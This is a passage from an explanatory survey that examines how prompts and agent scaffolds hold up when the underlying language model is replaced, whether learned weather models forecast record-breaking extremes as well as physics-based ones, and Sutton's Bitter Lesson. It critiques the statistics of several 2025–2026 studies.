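No learning rate was enough to prevent loss of plasticity. A weight penalty was enough in the simplest test, but the larger image network and the robot did best with a method that reinitializes units. The usual alternative is to discard the network and train a new one on both the old and new data, which can cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model.

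## What happens to prompts and agent scaffolds when the model is replaced?

Most companies that build products on a language model write prompts and software around a model that someone else trained, and they switch to a better model when one comes out. In the earlier cases, the data, scale or objective changed around a design. Here, the prompts and software stay fixed while the model changes.

A *prompt* is the text a model receives, including any standing instructions. *Chain-of-thought prompting* means asking the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, often just by adding the words "think step by step". It can help because the model produces one token at a time, and each step it writes becomes input for the next. Developers train a *reasoning model* to work through such steps without being asked. An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as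 opening a file or searching the web, and reads the result. The *scaffold*, which many sources call a "harness", consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model do this.

### A prompt that stopped helping

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, the independent researcher Khan (2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The first contained only the question, and the second also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The third, which Khan calls "Sculpting", told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and must use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, with no outside common sense.

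| Model | Problems | Question only | Step by step | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion" and explains it with individual answers. In one problem, Christina invites 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't show up. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice and answered 9 bags instead of 12. The ban on common sense prevented that mistake. GPT-5 made few such mistakes without the ban, and the ban caused new ones. It took "two times older" to mean three times the age, and it refused to take 10% off a sale price because the problem had not stated that price as a number.

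The evidence that the constrained prompt helped GPT-4o is weak, because it led by only four problems. Even if it corrected four answers and spoiled none, four fair coin flips would all land the same way one time in eight. One of the four problems is also faulty. It lists the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and states a rule that gives 18 as the next term, but the listed numbers do not follow that rule. The gaps between them are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which suggests 17, and the step-by-step prompt was marked wrong for that answer.

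The GPT-5 result is statistically stronger. The constrained prompt led to 79 errors and the step-by-step prompt to 48. Even in the least favourable case, where the two prompts failed on entirely different problems, the difference has a z-score of about 2.75. GPT-5 scored 94% unaided, which leaves little room for any prompt to improve it, but this ceiling does not explain why one prompt did worse than the other. The constrained prompt did no worse than the question alone, however, so on GPT-5 it was useless rather than harmful. It is unclear which model was tested, because Khan lists a GPT-5 version dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

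### Asking a reasoning model to reason

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They asked each question 25 times per prompt to measure how much a model's answers varied. Telling the models to "think step by step" rather than answer directly raised the average scores of all five non-reasoning models, with gains ranging from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini (within the noise) to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

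Among the three reasoning models, scores rose 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini but fell 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also took 20% to 80% longer to answer, which added about 10 to 20 seconds. High starting scores may have limited the two gains, but they cannot explain the loss or the extra time.

Asking a model to reason step by step looks more helpful when compared with telling it to answer directly, because the direct-answer instruction stops it from writing out its reasoning. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction, many of the ordinary models wrote out some steps anyway, so asking for them added less. Asking for steps could also make answers less reliable. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score rose, but the share of questions it got right in all 25 trials fell by 17.2%.

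### Examples age differently from instructions

A prompt can also contain information about the task. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on 195 Python programming tasks. They started from a plain request and tried four additions: two worked examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, a request to express the reasoning steps in code, and a *contrastive* prompt. The contrastive prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and shows correct and incorrect explanations. The researchers made the incorrect ones by shuffling the names and numbers in correct ones.

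The table gives the average number of tasks solved over three runs with the plain request, and the change each addition made.

| Model | Plain request | Two examples | Step by step | Contrastive | Steps in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |
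| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the gains from prompting fade across model generations for GPT, persist for Qwen and are mixed for Mistral. Their numbers fit this only loosely. In the GPT pair, the gain from two examples shrank, but the contrastive gain did not. Three of the four additions made Qwen2 worse, so it had almost no gains that could persist. Mistral Large has 123 billion parameters and the older model has 7 billion, so the models in that pair differ in size as well as generation.

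All three newer models did better with both prompts that included examples and slightly worse with both prompts that only asked for a way of reasoning. A likely reason is that examples show what the particular function should accept and return, which a model cannot get from training, however good that training is.

A ceiling effect is an unlikely explanation, because even the best combination solved fewer than half the tasks. Noise is a bigger problem. In an earlier study that used the same two-example prompt with GPT-4o, the examples raised its success rate on these 195 tasks by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 in the replication. GPT-3.5's gain was 4.3 points, so the two GPT-4o measurements differ almost as much as the old and new models do. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier, because the team wanted models trained before the test tasks were published.

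### Do new models make old scaffolds useless?

Engineers who build agents often say that each new model makes part of their scaffold obsolete. Yichao Ji, a founder of the agent company Manus, wrote in July 2025 that his team had rebuilt its agent framework four times. Lance Martin, an engineer at LangChain, wrote that month that he had built a research agent as a fixed sequence of steps because models called tools unreliably, and had to remove that structure when the models improved. These are developers' accounts of their own products, with no controlled comparison. Ji also attributed the rebuilds to better ways of arranging the model's input, which is a somewhat different cause from a change of model. The engineers' claim resembles Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that methods that exploit growing compute eventually beat those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

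Scaffolds can still make a large difference to recent models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tests were four sets of questions about what people in a story believe or want. Each strong model received 195 labelled questions and could write any program around the weaker model. The researchers then ran that program on all 3,900 questions.

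| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold it wrote for itself (average) | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, all 57 scaffolds (average) | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best scaffold | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold designed by people | 0.939 |

On these tests, a good scaffold raised scores more than moving to the larger model did. But many of the scaffolds replaced the small model more than they helped it. One written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question with ordinary code or fixed rules and scored 0.879. Another, by GPT-5.5, did so for 99% of questions and scored 0.903. Across the runs for which Qian and colleagues had records, accuracy rose with the share of questions answered this way (correlation 0.72).

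Replacing the model under such a scaffold would have almost no effect on the results, but they might change a great deal with different questions, because the code relies on regularities in these particular tests. In the BigToM set, for example, the wording often reveals whether a character saw the crucial event, and a few rules then determine the answer. The hidden questions came from the same four sources as the labelled ones, so the high scores do not show how well the rules would work on stories written differently.

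The builders also wrote separate scaffolds for a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its average score rose from 0.761 to 0.871, but 96% of that gain came from BigToM, where the model alone had scored 0.49 on questions with two possible answers, no better than guessing. The scaffold lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's in the matching comparison. Gemini alone already scored 0.98 on one test, so a scaffold could hardly improve it there. It had much more room to improve on Hi-ToM, where it scored 0.82 alone, but the scaffolds lowered that score by about 0.04 on average.

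Qian and colleagues propose a "headroom law", according to which scaffolds recover ability that a model has but fails to use. They base it on a correlation of 0.75 between a scaffold's gain and the room left above the model's own score. Some of that correlation follows from how the gain is calculated. If a scaffold's code answers 90% of questions correctly whatever the model, the gain is 0.90 minus the model's own score, so it rises with the room available even if the model has no unused ability.

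### Tuning a scaffold automatically

*HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 reads records of an agent's runs and edits its scaffold for up to 15 rounds. The team tested this with three models on five benchmarks and reports an average gain of 14.5 points, with weaker models gaining most. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 53.0% to 97.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 83.6% to 94.8%.

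Much of that contrast is a ceiling effect, since Sonnet could have gained at most 16.4 points. On WebShop, an online-shopping test where no model came near the maximum, the order reversed, with Qwen gaining 13 points, Sonnet 16 and GPT-5.4 18.

The size of the gains is also uncertain, because the team reports the best round on the same tasks it used for tuning. With 103 tasks and a 74% success rate, chance alone can give a score a standard deviation of up to about 4.3 points. The best of 15 rounds of useless edits could then appear to gain as much as 7.5 points on average. Chance cannot explain a gain of 44 points, but it could account for several of the smaller gains.

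A scaffold can also get worse while the model stays the same. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, GPT-5.4 scored 73.8% in the fourth round of edits, no better than at the start, and further edits lowered the score to 49.5%. Edits that helped with some questions hurt others. When the system kept several versions of the scaffold and sent each question to the version with the best record, the score reached 87.4%. Some failures that seem to come from an outdated scaffold may therefore come from using one scaffold for very different tasks.

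### Moving a scaffold to another model

Unlike those experiments, *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) carried finished scaffolds from one model to another. The team tuned scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.6 and then ran them unchanged on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The tasks came from GAIA2, which simulates a personal assistant on a smartphone. They tuned on one simulated user's phone, chose the best version on a second and tested on three others.

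AutoSaddler, the team's method, runs the agent on a batch of tasks, then has a coding agent study the failures, inspect the scaffold's code and write a correction. If the correction helps on that batch, the system tries it on the second user's tasks. The researchers compared AutoSaddler with reduced versions of itself, with GEPA, which rewrites only the prompt, and with Meta-Harness, which lets a coding agent edit the whole scaffold more freely.

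| Scaffold | Opus 4.6 | Change | Haiku 4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.0% | | 30.0% | |
| Meta-Harness | 53.2% | +0.2 | 30.2% | +0.2 |
| GEPA | 54.6% | +1.6 | 31.4% | +1.4 |
| AutoSaddler | 62.0% | +9.0 | 35.6% | +5.6 |
| AutoSaddler, shallow diagnosis | 57.8% | +4.8 | 29.2% | −0.8 |
| AutoSaddler, no check on other users | 50.6% | −2.4 | 26.9% | −3.1 |

The gains on Haiku range from 5.6 points to almost nothing, but this is weak evidence of uneven transfer because GEPA and Meta-Harness had also gained little on Opus. AutoSaddler's gain in points fell by less than half on Haiku, and its gain relative to each model's default score hardly changed (17% on Opus and 19% on Haiku).

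The version with shallow diagnosis is a better candidate for a gain that failed to transfer. It used a single model call to guess why a run had failed, without exploring the scaffold's code. Its corrections added 4.8 points on Opus and nothing on Haiku, although its scores varied by three to four points between runs. The version in the last row lacked the check on the second user's tasks and the step that drew lessons from earlier edits. It scored below the default scaffold even on Opus, so it had overfitted to one user's phone before anyone changed the model.

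This experiment moved scaffolds from a stronger model to a weaker one, but the engineers complained about upgrades. A scaffold written for a weak model may contain many precautions that a better model does not need, such as Khan's ban on common sense. Testing the complaint would require tuning a scaffold for an old model, running it unchanged on a newer one and comparing it with a scaffold re-tuned for the newer model. Automatic tuning makes this test more practical, since AutoSaddler needed only about 1,000 task runs to reach its best score on the second user's tasks.

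### Does a strong model still depend on its scaffold?

Opus 4.6, the stronger of the two models, also gained from a better scaffold on other work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, AutoSaddler raised its success rate from 37.3% to 46.9%. That scaffold was tuned on one Python project and tested on three others. The success rate rose by 17.4 points on the Python test project, but by only 5.5 on the Go project and 2.4 on the TypeScript project, so much of the improvement may have been specific to Python.

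On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 rose from 40% to 50%, a difference of only four of the 40 tasks tested. A hand-tuned scaffold reached 47.5%, which suggests that the default scaffold was a weak starting point. Even a strong model's score therefore depends partly on the software around it.

### What can a better model take over?

Instructions about how to reason are the part of a prompt that developers can most easily train into a model. The reasoning models in the Wharton test had already learned to work in steps, so asking them to do so added little. Precautions against a particular weakness are also likely to lose their value once the weakness is gone. Builders in Qian and colleagues' experiment seem to have allowed for this. On the story test where Gemini was already almost perfect, 73% of their scaffolds for it left the answering entirely to the model, compared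 with 40% of those for GPT-5.4-mini.

*HarnessX* tries to speed up this process by training Qwen3.5-9B on records of its own runs under successive scaffolds. The model's best scores were 41.7% on GAIA and 54.0% on WebShop, compared with 37.4% and 49.0% when only the scaffold was edited. The team says that the model internalised strategies from the scaffolds. That is plausible, but the comparison left the scaffold in place, and only a test without it could show how much the model had internalised.

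A new model still needs tools, because no amount of training lets it read a file that its software cannot open. Park and colleagues sorted AutoSaddler's corrections into changes to working code, such as new or repaired tools, and changes to text, such as prompts and reminders. The two kinds fixed similar shares of failed tasks (55% and 58%), but the text changes broke 17% of the tasks that had worked before, compared with 8% for the code changes. These figures describe edits under a single model, but they suggest re-examining the text first after an upgrade, since a general instruction affects many tasks that its author never considered.

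Facts about the job, such as the required output format or the user's own rules, also have to come from outside the model. Memory is harder to classify, as is the choice of which parts of a long record stay in the model's input. A model could in principle learn to keep its own notes and discard what it no longer needs, but it would still need somewhere to store them. Park and colleagues left memory out of their experiment, so their results give no evidence on this question.

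## Do learned weather models fail on weather they have never seen?

Weather forecasting allows an unusually direct comparison of hand-engineered and learned systems, because both can forecast the same days and the outcome is known within two weeks. Learned models now match or beat the best physics-based models on average accuracy. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether they also do so for weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

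### How each kind of model makes a forecast

Learned and physics-based weather models both usually start from an *analysis*, an estimate of the atmosphere's current state at every point on a grid. Forecasting centres produce it by combining observations with a recent physics-based forecast. A physics-based model then uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate the state a short time later, and repeats this until it reaches the day it is forecasting. It uses approximate formulas, designed by people, for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. The usual benchmark is HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with grid points about 9 kilometres apart.

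A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Its developers trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining decades of observations with an older version of its physics-based model. Learned models of this kind still depend on physics-based software for their training data and for the starting point of each forecast.

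The equations of motion still hold when a temperature record is broken, but a network fitted to ERA5 has no training examples of 41 °C in a place where the highest temperature was 39 °C. It may still have many examples of 41 °C from elsewhere, because one network forecasts the whole globe. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions. The University of Chicago's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* makes the same argument about learning from other regions.

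### The test on record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the first systematic global test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They defined records separately for each grid cell and calendar month. A cell's July heat record, for example, is its highest temperature in any July from 1979 to 2017, the training period for most of the models. For 2020, ERA5 contains 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. These records are not independent events, because a heatwave that breaks records in 100 cells at six successive time steps counts 600 times.

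The researchers compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with operational versions of the first two, which start from ECMWF's live analysis. They tested the learned models with frozen weights on 2018 and 2020, though FuXi was available only for 2020. Each learned model predicted a single value for each place and time, and the researchers measured accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE).

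Across all weather in 2020, every learned model except Pangu-Weather beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three beat it on wind. But HRES had the smallest error on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and smaller beyond five days.

The learned models mostly erred towards ordinary weather. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and they predicted fewer records than occurred. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

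Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and recommended running them in parallel with physics-based models. In *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from Zhang's institute, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, co-author Sebastian Engelke drew the stronger conclusion that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

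The ranking was the same in 2018 and 2020, across seasons and in most climate zones. It also held for the operational models. HRES beat the operational version of GraphCast even though GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned that version on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the 2020 test year. The 2020 records were therefore not new to it, which weakens the explanation that missing examples muted its forecasts. Something else may have muted them, unless the fine-tuning was too light to matter.

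### Why a good average misses extremes

In four replies, one from June and three from October 2026, researchers propose that much of the problem lies in the training objective and the scoring. Developers typically train single-value models to minimise squared or absolute error. The best forecast by squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, and the best by absolute error is their median.

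Suppose that, given the information available three days ahead, five temperatures are equally likely: 34, 36, 38, 40 and 42 °C. The local record is 39 °C, so the chance of breaking it is 40%. The average and the median are both 38 °C, and a model that forecasts 38 °C on all such days will never predict a record.

The table gives the RMSE of three ways to forecast these days.

| Forecast | All days | Record-breaking days only |
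|---|---|---|
| 38 °C, the average | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 41 °C every time | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| One of the five values at random | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Always forecasting 41 °C is the worst choice overall but by far the best on record-breaking days. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Choosing test cases by their outcome rewards forecasts that lean towards that outcome, because it leaves out the false alarms.

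Selecting only days above a temperature threshold also produces the growing error that looked like a cap. On days above 39 °C the average temperature is 41 °C, so the ideal forecast of 38 °C is 3 degrees too low. On days above 41 °C it is 4 degrees too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that, for any given forecast situation, even a perfect forecast of the average is too low on the selected days, and raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. Growing underestimation is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model cannot extrapolate.

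*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) also attributes error to the training recipe. It derives a bias that depends on the loss function and the training data but not on the architecture, provided the network is large enough. The loss function and the training data therefore both remain possible causes.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that comparing HRES with a learned average is not like for like. HRES forecasts one physically possible course of the weather, so it does not shrink towards the average. But the last row of the table shows that a single random outcome does worse than the average even on record-breaking days, so something else must explain HRES's advantage. HRES may lean towards extremes, have better information about those days, or benefit from the data used to score it, or the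 learned forecasts may be flatter than the ideal average. Averaging also matters least a day or two ahead, when few outcomes are still possible, yet Zhang and colleagues found HRES's largest advantage at that range.

### Two versions of the truth

Nobody has perfect measurements for every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against an analysis. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by scoring the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's live analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid and scored every model against both ERA5 and the live analysis. The table shows the RMSE of two-day forecasts for records identified in ERA5, in degrees for heat and metres per second for wind.

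| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against live analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against live analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

On heat, HRES is either clearly best or clearly worst depending on the reference used for scoring, even though the forecasts and selected events are the same. Cold records show the same reversal. Scoring each model against its own reference gives HRES 0.87 and the learned models about 1.4, which reproduces the original ranking. HRES also did best when Zhang and colleagues scored it and the operational models against the live analysis, but that analysis comes from the same ECMWF system as HRES.

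The forecaster's dilemma cannot explain this reversal, because it persisted when Van Velthoven and colleagues selected cases where GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record, whether or not one occurred. GraphCast had the smaller error when measured against ERA5 (1.07 versus 1.31), while HRES had the smaller error when measured against the live analysis (0.90 versus 1.09). A similar check by Zhang and colleagues had favoured HRES, but only against the live analysis.

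The result for wind is more robust, because HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records regardless of which datasets were used to identify the records and measure the errors. But when GraphCast and HRES both forecast a wind record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5.

### Misses and false alarms

Zhang himself co-authored one of the October replies, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It compared HRES with operational versions of three learned models for 2022 and scored all four against the live analysis. The table combines forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

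| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES forecast 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, while the learned models forecast between 0.4 and 0.6 times as many. Forecasting too many heat records helps HRES when the evaluation includes only records that occurred. But HRES forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so this bias doesn't explain its smaller errors on those.

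When Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, HRES generally outperformed the learned models, as in the original study. They then used a squared-error score that ignores correct forecasts of ordinary weather but counts false alarms. By that measure, HRES did considerably worse than every learned model at longer lead times.

The second score also favours one kind of error, because it penalises false alarms more than misses. If the record is 40 °C, forecasting 41 °C when the temperature reaches 39 °C incurs a penalty of 3, while forecasting 39 °C when it reaches 41 °C incurs only 1. This suits cautious forecasts of an average. A city that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a deadly heatwave needs the opposite weighting. As with a spam filter, the better system depends on how much harm each mistake does.

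The June reply, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), tried to remove the effect of cautious or bold forecasting. It converted each single-value forecast into probabilities for a range of outcomes, based on what had happened after similar forecasts. If 42 °C often follows a forecast of 38 °C, then a 38 °C forecast is converted into one that reflects how often 42 °C occurs. The only constraint was that a higher forecast must not lead to lower predicted temperatures. After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES on record-breaking weather in 2020 for every variable and lead time tested, including rainfall and air pressure.

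This measures how much information a forecast contains, but a user can benefit from that information only by making the same correction in advance. The researchers fitted the correction to the same forecasts they scored. They also tried fitting it to 2018 and 2019 instead, for HRES and Pangu-Weather only, and the ranking mostly held for the most extreme 1% of values. The loss from using older data was generally larger for rarer events. The results may also depend on the year and reference used, since HRES did best at short lead times when the October study applied the same kind of correction to forecasts for 2022.

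### Forecasts that give probabilities

Most weather services base probabilities on an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or calculations. If 20 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a new record is 40%. Newer learned models also produce ensembles, and their developers train them to reproduce the whole range of outcomes, so averaging need not remove the extremes.

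The *Brier score* of such a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In the five-temperature example, the chance of a record is 40%. A forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a forecast of 0% and 0.60 for 100%. Understating or exaggerating the risk therefore worsens the expected score, and a score with this property is called *proper*. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, and a tail version adds up only those beyond the record.

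Wessel and colleagues used these scores to compare ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They used the same 1979 to 2017 baseline for records. Because weather services routinely correct their forecasts statistically, they also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a simple correction of this kind, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

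| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

Re-tuning the physics-based system removed most of the complete misses, so part of the original gap came from an ensemble that was too narrow, which new settings can fix. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was still about 12% better than the re-tuned system's.

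Both learned ensembles also scored better than the physics-based one when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither was trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at a lead time of 3 days and 19% at 3.5 days, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. But half of the station records were still hotter than every member of either learned ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one.

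The results also depend on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. The live analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time. An older learned ensemble trained on ERA5 did better than the physics-based one when scored against ERA5 but worse when scored against the live analysis. Learned models reproduce the peculiarities of the dataset they were fitted to, so the station results are the most useful.

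A temperature that broke the 1979–2017 record in 2022 was also not necessarily hotter than everything in a model's training data. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the archived 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021, which may include a hotter temperature from 2018 to 2021.

Van Velthoven and colleagues closed that gap by defining records against data from 1979 to 2021. They tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on heat, cold and wind records in 2022. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' tail scores against ERA5 were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind, three of the four were 16% to 19% better two days ahead, but GenCast-mini, a reduced version of a larger model, was 29%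 worse.

For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew as the threshold rose further above the record. At two standard deviations above the record (based on the year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum), the learned ensembles scored 55% to 62% better. Only 28 cases remained at that threshold, many of them neighbouring cells in the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from avoiding false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred.

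Even at the record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from days when no record was broken. On record-breaking days, its full CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, and 18% worse for the 28 most extreme cases. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it doesn't show that a model can predict unprecedented heat when it occurs. The results for extreme cold are better evidence. Two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's average tail error in the cases that occurred was 0.38 degrees, about half the physics-based ensemble's 0.74.

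Using ERA5 to define the records may also disadvantage the physics-based ensemble, because its climate differs slightly from ERA5's. Against the live analysis, the three ensembles that start from ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based one at the heat record, though most did better than it at more extreme thresholds.

### Which claims conflict?

The studies largely agree that learned models that issue a single value forecast too few records, and that their forecasts are usually too mild on the days when records fall. The October study that Zhang co-wrote reproduced his original ranking with newer data. A user who treats such a forecast as the most extreme weather to prepare for will be badly misled.

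The explanation is disputed. Zhang and colleagues considered the effect of averaging but expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same history. The ensemble results count against that prediction for heat and cold, at least relative to the physics-based ensemble. The evidence is mixed for wind, where only one of the four learned ensembles still beat the physics-based one ten days ahead at the most extreme thresholds.

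The two ensemble studies also differ on heat records. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted too few, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many of the most extreme ones. Both can be right because they used different references, grids and thresholds. Similar differences probably explain why WeatherNext 2 missed fewer records outright in the first study but scored slightly worse on observed records in the second.

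Neither study shows that learned models can extrapolate in general. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits beyond the training distribution. They conclude only that such limits do not yet make probabilistic forecasts of record heat worse than the operational physics-based ones. Their evidence covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. They leave open whether learned models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rainfall beyond the historical record.

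### A decisive test

The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of the same model, one on all the data and one without the most extreme events, and test both on those events. If both copies underestimate the extremes equally, the cause is the training objective. If only the second copy fails, it could not extrapolate. Repeating the comparison with a model trained on squared error and a probabilistic one would show whether a better objective makes up for missing examples.

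Some of this evidence exists for tropical cyclones, and it favours Zhang and colleagues. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a learned model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. Zhang and colleagues cite a large improvement in one model's cyclone forecasts when the training data included such storms. A network can use data from other regions to learn about a temperature that is a record in one grid cell, but it has no other region to learn from when the strongest storms are removed everywhere.

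A climate well outside the training record would be a harder test, because the usual weather would change along with the extremes. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) partly addresses this by fitting learned climate emulators to the years 1979 to 1988 and testing them on 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, the designs that performed best when trained on the cool season and tested on the warm one also performed best on the later climate. This result helps in choosing between learned designs, but it does not compare them with a physics-based model, and four decades of warming is a modest change.

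To test a larger change in climate, researchers would have to use simulated weather from a much warmer world. They could train a learned model on simulations of the present climate, then score its forecasts against the warmer simulation, which provides an exact correct answer. The physics-based model used for comparison would have to differ from the one that produced the simulation, because otherwise it would have the same equations and approximations as the simulation. It might fail too, since people tuned its formulas for clouds and turbulence to match the present climate.

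## Do more compute and data always favour learned designs over hand-engineered ones?

Physics-based and learned weather models are still close rivals. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks rivalries of this kind have a predictable end. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually win by a large margin. His argument has four steps:

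1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, so far more of it becomes available soon after a typical research project ends.
2. Two general methods, search and learning, keep improving as they receive more computation.
3. Knowledge that people build into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off and the knowledge gets in the way.
4. Researchers should therefore build in methods for making discoveries, and leave the discoveries to the machine.

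Sutton gives two reasons against building knowledge into a system. Researchers who work on this have less time for methods that scale, and the added knowledge tends to complicate the system so that extra computation helps less. Comparing two systems can test only the second reason, because the first is about how researchers spend their time.

### Sutton's four cases

The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and Sutton notes that learning played little part in it. The match is therefore good evidence that more computation helps, but not that learned designs beat hand-engineered ones, since people must write the rules for judging a position if the program doesn't learn them.

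Go is better evidence for his view. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with a *value function*, an estimate of how good a position is, learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced edge detection and hand-designed descriptions of small image patches.

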